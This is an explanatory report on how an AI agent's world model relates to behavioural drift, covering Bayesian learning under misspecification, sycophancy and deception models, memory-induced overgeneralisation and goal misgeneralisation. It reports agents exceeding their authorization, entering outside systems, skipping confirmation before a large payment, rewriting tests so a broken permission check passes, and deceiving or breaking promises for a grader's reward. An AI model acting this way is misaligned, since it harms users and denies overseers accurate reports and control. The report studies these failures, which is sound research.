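# How an AI system's internal model of its environment shapes behavioural drift

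## What a world model, a boundary and drift are

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, buying shares or moving a robot arm. After each action, it receives some information about the result and chooses the next one. To choose well, it needs some picture of its surroundings and how they respond to its actions. Researchers call this picture a world model. Behavioural drift occurs when a system's behaviour moves away from what its developers or users intended, as its circumstances change or over a long run of work.

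A wrong world model can cause drift by turning sensible choices into harmful ones. An agent that mistakes a live company server for part of a training exercise may attack it. An agent that has the facts right but gives little weight to harm may attack it too. The two attacks look the same from outside, which is a large part of why drift is hard to explain.

### World models, explicit and implicit

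The narrow definition comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write a world model as a learned function f:

(predicted next state, predicted reward) = f(current state, action)

On their account, such a function differs from other predictors in three ways: its predictions depend on what the agent does, it can run on its own output to produce a trajectory of many steps, and something uses the results to make decisions. A weather forecast meets the last two conditions, but it is not a world model in this sense because the forecaster's actions don't affect the weather.

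In an explicit world model, this function is a separate component, a learned simulator. The agent proposes several sequences of actions, runs each one through the simulator, adds up the predicted rewards and follows the sequence with the highest total. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) gives two examples. In an early system, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside its own learned simulation and then moved it to the real task. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, predicts only the quantities needed for planning and never reconstructs the board. Zidan and colleagues report that this was enough for superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi. A world model can therefore leave out most of the world and still work. A characteristic failure is model bias, in which small errors compound over a long imagined trajectory, and an agent that trains inside the simulator may learn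 to exploit them.

Many current agents are language models with no separate simulator. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses a broader definition of a world model that can include them, namely any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu also explains how a language model could acquire one. An agent's work is recorded as text that begins with a task and then alternates between observations and actions. A single network trained only to continue such text has to predict both the agent's next action, which makes it a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and the environment's response, which makes it a world model.

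Researchers disagree about how good the result is. Zhu cautions that a model can produce plausible sequences and still be bad at predicting what an unfamiliar action will do. Zidan and colleagues are more sceptical and hold that language models generally lack a persistent representation of the state of the world.

Research on drift can avoid this dispute by defining a system's beliefs through its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, start from the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description predicts what the bear will do, whatever goes on in its head. They likewise represent an AI system by a structural causal model, a set of equations that fix how each variable depends on the others and on chance, chosen to match the system's behaviour. A belief is then any statement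 of probability that follows from the model, such as "this action leads to that event with probability 0.8". The structural causal model serves as the system's implicit world model, without implying anything about the system's inner workings. Bellot and colleagues call a system grounded in an environment when its model gives the true effects of every decision there, which does not guarantee that the system will be grounded in a different environment.

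Papers differ in how they use "explicit" and "implicit". *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) reserves "explicit" for simulators that people program by hand and calls every learned network "implicit". Under that definition, MuZero's model would be implicit, whereas this report classes it as explicit.

In Zhu's formal set-up, the agent is told its task but not which environment it is in. Its observations may reveal only part of the underlying state, so it has to infer the rest from them and from its past actions. A website and a careful replica of it may yield the same observations for a long time.

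### Boundary and scope

"Boundary" can mean several things, and an agent may respect a boundary in one sense while crossing it in another. The technical boundary is what the system can actually reach, such as the files its credentials open and, if its network is connected, the internet. The stated scope is what its instructions allow it to act on. The system's understanding of both is part of its world model, and may be wrong about either.

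Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, describe a hypothetical coding agent told to modify certain files. It keeps to those files at first but later moves into forbidden directories. Its technical boundary was wider than its stated scope, so only the agent's own conduct could keep it within that scope.

An agent may also face limits that no instruction mentions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines an authorization boundary as the set of operations an agent may perform to fulfil a request. It covers the data the agent may read, the tools it may use, the objective it may pursue and how long it may continue. Professional norms and the environment's policies help set this boundary. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email and supplies the contact record it needs. The agent then queries private customer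 records and searches a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. No attacker misled it, and the tools worked as designed. A human assistant would have known not to do this even without a rule, and much of the argument about unspecified boundaries is about whether we can expect the same of an agent.

The AI developer Anthropic sets separate requirements for network isolation and scope when outside evaluators test its models. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), tests of hacking ability should run without internet access by default, and every prompt should also state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. The prompt should phrase a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim ("You do not have internet access").

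A claim that the agent has no internet access becomes part of its world model, and it may be false. If the agent then reaches the internet, the claim gives it some reason to doubt that what it has reached is real. An instruction to stay within scope applies whether or not the agent can reach the internet. In the 2026 incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems, Anthropic found that the prompts falsely claimed there was no internet access and did not state which systems were in scope.

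### Distribution shift and drift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), on software engineering with AI agents, distinguishes two forms. In data drift, the inputs change, so that P_prod(x) ≠ P_train(x), where "prod" stands for production, when the system is in real use. This happens, for example, when an agent trained on small, tidy programs has to work on a large, untidy one. In concept drift, the right response to the same input changes, so that P_prod(y | x) ≠ P_train(y | x). For example, a command that was harmless in training may delete a customer's records in production. Concept drift is worse for an agent because it can't be detected from the input alone.

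Bellot and colleagues define a shift by its cause. Two environments differ on a variable when the equation that determines its value differs, or when the random factors that affect it have a different distribution. For example, if an address always led to a mock server in training and now leads to a live one, a single mechanism has changed, but everything on the agent's screen may look the same.

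A robust system could go through many changes in the situations it faces (shift) without its behaviour changing (drift). In drift between training and deployment, the system itself stays the same, but its behaviour changes because the situations are different. *AI Deception* (2025) connects this kind of drift to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

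Behaviour can also drift across stages of training, as the system itself changes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared an early and a late snapshot of OpenAI's model o3 from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot further on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, the reverse was true. The copies then did a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing and keeping an explicit promise.

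The early snapshot broke the promise in 40% of runs after documents in which the grader favoured finishing, and in 24% after documents in which it favoured honesty. The late snapshot did so in 87% and 9% of runs, respectively. Between the two snapshots, the model's behaviour had come to depend much more on what it had learned about its grader.

Later training does not always change behaviour this much. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances of language models on topics such as abortion. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, set the stances, and later training on preferences between answers barely changed them. The two findings are compatible, because this result holds for two popular preference datasets and concerns stances on public questions rather than readiness to break a promise. Providers may also update a model after release, as *From Determinism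 to Delegation* points out, and this can change an agent built on the model even if the agent's owner has done nothing.

An AI system can drift within one long run even though its weights stay the same, because the text it works from changes as its instructions fall further back and a history of its actions builds up. Arike and colleagues defined goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original instructed goal over time, and measured it in a simulated investment fund. An agent with the goal of cutting emissions, for example, received messages that favoured profit but was never ordered to switch goals. If it put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its goal when there was no pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score would be 0.2. All four models they tested, which are now old, drifted to some degree.

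Newer agents do better at this test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that they mostly keep to their goal under direct pressure, but often drift when their context contains the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models for changes of persona over long coding sessions and found that compaction, which replaces a long working record with a summary, did not reliably reset the persona.

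*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) formally defines drift in this last setting. Drift begins at step d if, up to d, the agent's run matches at least one run that would carry out the task faithfully, but from d onward it departs at some point from every such run. The agent may return to useful work for a few steps and then stray again, so a spot check late in the run can miss the problem. The definition also assumes that someone can say which runs are faithful, so if nobody has settled the boundary of the task, the point where drift begins is also undefined.

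### The decision rule

To see how a world model feeds into drift one needs a rule that leads from beliefs to actions. The standard one is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as a weighted average over its possible outcomes o:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of the outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is the outcome's utility, a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. Bellot and colleagues apply the rule to AI systems, but take the probabilities from the agent's own model, given what it observes. These may differ from the true probabilities. They assume the rule and do not show that any language model computes such sums. The rule is useful because it separates what an agent believes from what it aims at.

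*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses agents that plan with two separate learned models, one of how states follow from actions and another of how much reward each state brings. Improving the model of states should make such an agent act more competently in new situations. But if its model of reward is biased, the same improvement can make its behaviour worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

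Suppose an agent has found a target and can either act on it at once or ask first. Acting gains 10, but if the target is real and not part of an exercise, acting also does harm that subtracts 100. Asking first gains only 2, whether or not the target is real, because it takes time.

| | Target is simulated | Target is real |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| Ask first | 2 | 2 |

If p is the probability the agent gives to "real", acting is worth 10 − 100p and asking is worth 2, so the agent acts only if p is below 0.08. When p is 0.2, acting is worth −10, so the agent asks. If p falls to 0.05, acting is worth 5, so it acts. It also acts if p stays at 0.2 but the weight on harm falls from 100 to 10, because acting is then worth 10 − 2 = 8.

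An observer who sees the agent act cannot tell which of these changes took place. The agent acts whenever c × p is less than 8, where c is the weight on harm, so a false belief that makes p too small leads to the same act as a wrong goal that makes c too small.

Decision theorists have long known a version of this problem. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes a woman who thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovery. Money would mean more to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together. The bets she accepts on his recovery therefore depend on both her belief and how much she would value the money in each case, so nobody can infer the 10% from the bets alone. Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory, conceded in a letter to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

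In the machine-learning paper *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) conclude that a few observed actions are often not enough to identify one set of preferences. In their example, a walker takes a needlessly long route to a vegetarian café. The walker may have wanted to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop on the short route, or may have preferred a noodle shop and not known it was closed.

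More observations help if the circumstances vary in the right way. Suppose new evidence moves both agents in the example to a belief of 0.5. Acting is now worth −40 to the agent with a weight of 100 on harm, so it asks, while the agent with a weight of 10 still acts because acting is worth 5. Højmark and colleagues relied on the same idea. A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended objective as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the experimenters changed what the model believed about the grader and observed how it behaved. This method depends on the belief actually changing, which is harder to check in a language model than in a table.

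The main explanations of drift differ over which part of the calculation went wrong. The agent may choose well given a false model, as in the formal treatment in *Epistemic Traps* (2026), and act because it puts the probability that the target is real at 0.05 when the target is real. Its model may be accurate but its goal wrong, with a weight of 10 on harm where its developers intended 100. It may have had no instruction about whether it was allowed to act on a target it could reach, because nobody had specified that boundary. Or commitment to the task may have distorted its model, so that the prospect of gaining 10 lowered its estimate of the probability that the target was real from 0.2 to 0.05.

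## Drift as reasonable action on a false picture

A false belief can turn a sensible choice into a harmful one, but it is less clear how such a mistake could last, because an agent that keeps acting on a false belief also keeps receiving evidence against it. The best argument that it can last comes from economics, where Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo study people who learn from experience but interpret it through a wrong theory of their world. *Epistemic Traps* applies their results to AI systems and concludes that sycophancy, hallucination and deception can be stable best responses to a misspecified model, meaning that none of the beliefs it allows is true. If so, more experience of the same kind would not remove these behaviours.

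### Learning when the truth is not an option

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give the example of a coin that lands heads half the time and a learner who considers only four possible rates of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. As the flips accumulate, a learner who follows Bayes' rule becomes certain that the rate is 0.6, so more data does not correct the error.

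The statistician Berk proved the general result in 1966. A Bayesian's beliefs gather on whichever candidates lie closest to the truth, where the measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q ‖ Q_θ) = Σ Q(y) × log( Q(y) / Q_θ(y) )

Here Q(y) is the true probability of outcome y, Q_θ(y) is its probability under candidate θ, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. For the coin, the divergence is about 0.02 for the candidate 0.6 and 0.09 for the candidate 0.3. If the learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75, their divergences are equal, and the learner alternates forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

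Unlike a learner watching coin tosses, an agent affects the evidence it sees. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The student's results vary by chance, so the student usually does better after a very bad performance and worse after a very good one. The instructor's theory leaves out this chance variation, so the instructor attributes every change to the feedback and concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm. Further lessons seem to confirm this.

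### The loop from behaviour to belief and back

*Epistemic Traps* builds the same kind of loop for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. When a user is mistaken, the assistant can either agree or correct the mistake. The user approves of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The assistant wrongly treats agreement and honesty as opposite ends of one scale. It believes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a user who usually approves of both.

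Suppose the user approves of 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections. An assistant that knew this would correct the user. An assistant with the one-scale model that happens to start by agreeing goes through these steps:

1. It agrees, and the user approves 60% of the time.
2. It adopts the value of θ that this record contradicts least, which is 0.6.
3. It infers that correcting would win approval only 40% of the time.
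4. It therefore agrees again, and the new data look like the old.

If the assistant had started by correcting, it would have settled on θ = 0.2 and kept correcting. In general, if it agrees a fraction π of the time, its belief settles at θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H). With these numbers, agreement sustains itself once the assistant agrees more than 75% of the time.

The loop does not always settle. If the user approves of only 20% of agreements (p_S) and 40% of corrections (p_H), agreeing leads to θ = 0.2, which favours correcting, and correcting leads to θ = 0.6, which favours agreeing. In this model, honesty is the only lasting outcome when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it, so rewarding honesty more than agreement is not enough. *Epistemic Traps* applies the same mathematics to hallucination, with a fluent falsehood in place of agreement.

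The general definitions follow the same steps. Let Q(·|a) be the true distribution of outcomes after action a, and let Θ be the set of models θ that the agent can represent, each with its own predictions Q_θ(·|a). The agent is misspecified if, for some action, even its best model misses the truth:

min over θ in Θ of KL( Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a) ) > 0

Now let π(a) be how often the agent takes each action. The models that its own data contradict least are those that minimise the average divergence, weighted by its behaviour:

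Θ*(π) = argmin over θ in Θ of Σ π(a) × KL( Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a) )

An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if, when the agent always takes it, the action has the highest expected utility under some belief confined to Θ*(π). In other words, the action looks best under the best available explanation of the evidence it produces.

Rationalisability extends this idea to sets of actions. For a set S, let Γ(S) contain every action that is a best response to some belief in Θ*(π), where π is some mixture of actions in S. S is self-justifying if S ⊆ Γ(S), and an action is Berk-Nash rationalisable if it belongs to a self-justifying set. For the user who seldom approves of anything, neither agreeing nor correcting is an equilibrium, but both are rationalisable because each leads to a belief that justifies the other.

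Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, proved that every action a learner takes infinitely often lies in the largest self-justifying set. The set therefore bounds long-run behaviour, but it may include actions that no learner would keep taking, just as learning may not reach some Berk-Nash equilibria.

### Deception with numbers

Suppose that deceiving gains 5 if it goes undetected and loses 20 if it is detected, while honesty is worth 0. If an agent believes the chance of detection is θ, its expected payoff from deceiving is 5(1 − θ) − 20θ = 5 − 25θ, which is positive only when θ is below 0.2. Suppose also that the true chance is 0.5, so deceiving loses 7.5 on average. The agent's long-run behaviour depends on which values of θ it can believe.

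| Possible beliefs about detection | Belief after much deceiving | Apparent value of deceiving | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 | +1.25 | Always deceives |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.5 | −7.5 | Honest, but fragile |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.5 | −7.5 | Always honest |

The agent in the first row is locked in. It sees half of its deceptions fail, moves to the most pessimistic belief it can hold, and still expects to profit. Raising the true chance of detection to 0.9 would not change its mind. A larger penalty could, though. If detection cost 50, deceiving would seem to be worth 5 − 0.15 × 55 = −3.25 and the agent would stop. *Epistemic Traps* holds that deception depends on the shape of the agent's beliefs rather than on the size of penalties, but the penalty enters its own formula for the threshold:

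critical chance = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F)

V_S, V_F and V_H are the payoffs from successful deception, failed deception and honesty. Here the formula gives 5/25 = 0.2.

In the second row, the range of beliefs includes the truth, so the model is not misspecified, but an honest agent never tests its belief. If it starts at 0.4, it stays honest and never learns that the figure is 0.5. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which nothing the agent observes contradicts its beliefs, though they may be wrong about actions it never takes. An agent that starts at 0.1 tries deception, because deception seems to be worth 2.5.

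Deception counts as rationalisable for this agent, but a learner with a complete memory would eventually stop deceiving permanently, because after enough failures its belief would approach 0.5. The agent can relapse repeatedly only if it forgets, for instance because it sees only its most recent steps. Many language-model agents have roughly this limitation.

The agent in the third row is safe because even its most optimistic belief, 0.3, makes deception worth −2.5. It would stay honest even if nobody were checking. Its safety comes from pessimism and does not require an accurate picture, which is why *Epistemic Traps* proposes redesigning agents' priors as a remedy.

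The paper's own parameters give the same three cases. Successful deception is worth 100, detected deception −100 and honesty 10, so deception has the higher expected value when the chance of detection is below 90/200 = 0.45. The paper's three agents believe that this chance is below 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.6, or above 0.9. An agent that puts it at 0.1 expects deception to be worth 80, and one that puts it at 0.9 expects −80.

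### What the experiments measured

The researchers tested both models of misbehaviour on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, all well behind today's leading systems. They did not retrain these systems. Each run had 50 steps, and at every step the prompt listed the last ten choices and their results to represent the agent's accumulated evidence.

In the sycophancy experiment, a user voiced a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. Its prompt included an instruction to maximise a satisfaction score of 0 or 1. The researchers used a 10 × 10 grid to vary the probability that each choice would score 1, with ten runs at each point. They then drew phase diagrams showing which behaviour the model settled on under each combination of probabilities.

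The maps showed four regions with borders near 0.5, as the theory predicts. Models settled on correcting where only correcting was usually rewarded, and on agreeing where only agreeing was. Where both were usually rewarded, different runs ended with different behaviour, and some stuck to agreeing. Models switched between the two most often where neither was usually rewarded.

This matches the theory, but a much simpler rule would produce broadly the same map. A model with no picture of the user could repeat a choice that just scored 1 and switch after a 0. The paper's benchmark for an accurate agent also already knows both probabilities. An agent that has to learn them could get stuck too, even if it treats the two choices separately, if it has a short memory and rarely tries the alternative.

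A different test, which the experiments did not include, could separate these explanations. It would give the model a record of 80 agreements, of which the user approved 48, and 20 corrections, of which the user approved 16. An agent that treats the two separately would calculate success rates of 60% for agreement and 80% for correction, so it would correct the user. An agent with the one-scale model would count both the 48 approved agreements and the 4 rejected corrections as evidence that agreement works, arrive at θ = 0.52, and agree.

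In the deception experiment, the model chose between exploiting a security flaw and reporting it, while the true chance of detection ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A different prompt set up each of the three kinds of agent. The overconfident agent exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain. The pessimistic agent almost never did, even when there was no risk. The agent with the middle range exploited the flaw less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely once the risk passed 0.45.

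These results are weaker confirmation than they appear, because the prompts could have produced much of the behaviour directly. The overconfident agent's prompt put the risk below 10% and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that follows this prompt will ignore its failures, whatever it would otherwise have concluded from them. The pessimistic agent's prompt said that safety was its highest priority, which changes the agent's goal as well as its belief. The third prompt supplied the rule for estimating risk, which was to take the observed frequency and clip it to the range from 0.10 to 0.60. An estimate based on only ten steps varies widely, so one would expect some exploitation above the threshold from any learner with a short memory.

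The deception experiment therefore shows that models follow instructions about how to treat evidence, not that they hold beliefs that evidence cannot change. The sycophancy experiment is better evidence because its prompt let the model draw its own conclusions, but its results could come from either a misspecified belief or a habit.

### Whether language models learn this way

The theory also assumes that the learner moves towards the best-fitting belief it can represent. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models on biased coins, for which the correct answer can be calculated. Every model started with a bias towards heads. When the prompt stated the coin's true bias, models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, largely regardless of the stated value. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat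 better. Examples of flips had more effect than the stated bias. Three examples noticeably improved predictions, although even 100 did not remove the whole error.

Gupta and colleagues showed models 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads fell from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Bayes' rule fitted the models' predictions better when older flips gradually counted for less than when every flip counted equally. They attribute most of the remaining error to poor starting beliefs and little of it to faulty updating.

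The coin experiments support the idea that language models learn from their context in a roughly Bayesian way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise models such learning as inference about hidden concepts. But the coin results conflict with the example of the locked-in agent, because evidence outweighed the stated belief in those experiments. The overconfident agent kept to its stated belief despite the evidence, most likely because its prompt also told it how to treat failures.

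There is also evidence against the Bayesian description. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a finding by Falck and colleagues that language models violate the martingale property. This property requires a learner's current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing more data. They concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general, although the newer paper reports a way to stabilise the models' predictions and make them coherent.

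Exact Bayesian updating may not matter much. Esponda and Pouzo point out that maximum likelihood, a standard method that uses no prior, arrives at the same closest fit in simple settings like the coin. The locked-in case does need a firm limit on what the agent can believe, and neither set of experiments found one in a language model. The theory establishes that reasonable action on a false picture could produce lasting misbehaviour, but whether this happens in any real model is still an open question.

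### Records that go stale or spread too far

An agent's picture can also become false during its work, without any limit on what it can believe. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses "state drift" for a lasting gap between an agent's written record of its situation and the true situation. If s_t is the true state at step t and ŝ_t is the record, D(s_t, ŝ_t) measures the share of facts that the record omits or gets wrong. Adding this up over a run of T steps gives the cumulative drift:

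Δ_T = Σ D(s_t, ŝ_t)

The study ran one small model, Gemma 2B, on two text tasks. In one, a resource the agent needed could become unavailable without notice. The gap appeared early, and the runs in which it persisted failed. Giving the agent a longer context did not help.

The study attributes the drift to the use of ordinary language as a record, but its results suggest a simpler cause. The agent did not observe the change, so a record in any format would have gone stale. The study's evidence that the agent's reasoning stayed coherent is also weak, because it measured only the length of the reasoning text. Still, the case differs usefully from misspecification, because an agent with a stale record can represent the truth and would correct the record if it observed the environment again.

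In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that harmless experiences can stop an agent from checking before it acts. They gave agents minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. One note read, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, the agent had to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It applied the configuration without asking first in all ten runs with the note, and in none of the ten without it.

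The table shows the share of runs in which agents acted without asking, across 100 high-stakes scenarios from everyday life. In each scenario, an agent that inspected the situation would have found a reason to check with the user first.

| Claude model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
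| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Liang and colleagues chose scenarios that lay outside the original permission, so these figures show how the problem can arise but do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. Overgeneralisation happens at the time of writing if the note covers situations in which the lesson of the original session is not warranted. Model judges rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. An agent that trusts such a note acts reasonably, but on a false picture of what the user allowed.

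The agent can also overgeneralise when it reads its memory, so a false statement in the record cannot be the whole explanation. Transcripts preserve the original circumstances, yet they still raised the rate of unsafe action. For Opus 4.8, they raised it as much as notes did. Narrower wording in the notes also made less difference than one might expect. Notes that the judges rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe action in 79% of runs, against 86% for the broadest.

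Some notes also led agents to skip checks they could have run without bothering anyone. In one case, a user asked for speed during a chore, and Sonnet 4.6 recorded this as a general preference. When later asked to fix an unreliable login system, it switched on a fallback without opening the configuration, so it never read that the fallback would admit people without authentication. Like the honest agent that never tests its belief about detection, Sonnet 4.6 acted in a way that kept it from seeing evidence that could have corrected it.

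Another experiment fits the false-picture explanation less well. Agents first fixed outdated software tests for correct code and took notes on the procedure. They were then given a correct test that failed because a safeguard was broken. In 82% of runs with its notes, compared with 3% without memory, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the defect. In one case, a faulty permission check gave administrator rights to an unknown role. Opus 4.7 noted the bug, so it was not mistaken about the code, but it rewrote the test anyway. It may have misjudged what the user wanted or given more weight to a passing test than to a working safeguard.

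## Drift as skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

An accurate picture of its environment does not guarantee that an AI system will behave as intended. Opus 4.7 described the faulty permission check correctly and still rewrote the test that would have caught it. An agent may understand its situation well and act against its developers' wishes because training left it with a different goal from the one they intended. More accurate information would not correct such an agent and, as Ngo and colleagues argue, could make it better at achieving the wrong goal.

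An agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal skilfully even when the reward is exactly right. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent's actions, regardless of the goal behind them. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, they earn the same reward, so something else has to determine which one the agent acquires. The difference shows only in a new situation where the two goals lead to different actions.

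### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Their best-known one uses CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places within the agent's reach, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

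The coin had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The usual summary, that the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin, is therefore too simple. The agent could also have learned to head for the wall rather than to run right, although follow-up tests favoured "move right".

Placing the coin in a random location in just 2% of training levels made the agent go after it far more reliably, and randomising its location in more levels helped further.

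The same team trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner. The researchers also trained mice with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around that corner. Going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward, but the mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, it could choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Whether this was a mistake is debatable, because the training reward fitted "yellow things" as well as it fitted "lines". Langosco and colleagues count the result as misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted lines.

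Their last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth picking up. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the surplus keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward. Collecting keys, which the agent had learned as a means of opening chests, now worked like a goal of its own.

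Langosco and colleagues propose that such failures occur only if training is varied enough to produce robust skills and some proxy correlates with the intended goal during training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are common, so the researchers expect the outcome to depend mostly on which goal is easier to learn. A proxy has an advantage if it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants.

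### Agents that change their own situation

In CoinRun, the experimenters moved the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed with two simple grid games that an agent can also cause the shift itself.

In the first, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once they are gone. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In a 200-step test, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, which left them in a situation the 25-step agent had rarely encountered in training. That agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered the world without monsters, and it behaved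 almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

In the second game, the agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. It learns continuously, and nobody resets the game. At first the agent chopped so poorly that trees were always plentiful, and every improvement in chopping increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees in most copies of the game, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop very little when six or fewer trees remained. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent drove them extinct.

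Shah and colleagues classify both cases as pursuit of wrong goals, "collect shields" and "chop as fast as possible". A false model of the environment would explain them about as well. An agent that wanted apples but expected more monsters would also hoard shields. The woodcutter had no experience of scarcity until its own chopping caused it, so it may not have known how slowly trees grow back when few are left, and its later recovery fits that explanation. Their definition doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it attributes a goal to any system whose behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not the system represents that goal internally.

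### Why reward alone cannot settle the goal

A mathematical argument can rule out a false picture of the environment by assumption. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe an environment as a diagram of chance variables, the agent's decisions and a utility that depends on them. A shift σ changes how some chance variables behave. S is the set of versions of the environment available in training, U is the training objective and V is a rival goal. E[U | σ, π] is the expected value of U when the agent follows policy π in the version produced by σ.

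Goal-environment ambiguity means that U and V have the same best policies throughout training:

argmax over π of E[U | σ, π] = argmax over π of E[V | σ, π], for every σ in S

A goal V diverges substantially from a goal U if, in some version of the environment, every policy that is best for V does very badly on U. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it acts optimally for U in training but, in new versions of the environment, acts optimally for V and very badly for U.

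Lemma 1 connects these definitions. Suppose a training process may produce any agent that is optimal for U on S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, the process may produce an agent that misgeneralises. The proof constructs one:

1. Take an agent that has a correct model of the environment and pursues V perfectly in every version of it.
2. In training, the best policies for V are also the best for U, so this agent earns as much reward as any agent can.
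3. The training process may therefore produce it.
4. In the version where the goals diverge, the agent still pursues V perfectly and does very badly on U.

For CoinRun, let U be reaching the coin as fast as possible and V reaching the right-hand end as fast as possible. The table shows the points each goal earns in a test where the coin lies off the fastest route to the end.

| Goal the agent pursues | Coin at the end (training) | Coin elsewhere (test) |
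|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Reach the right-hand end | 10 | 0 |

The table shows the ambiguity in the training column and the divergence in the test column. An agent in the bottom row misgeneralises, even though it may know exactly where the coin is and how to get there.

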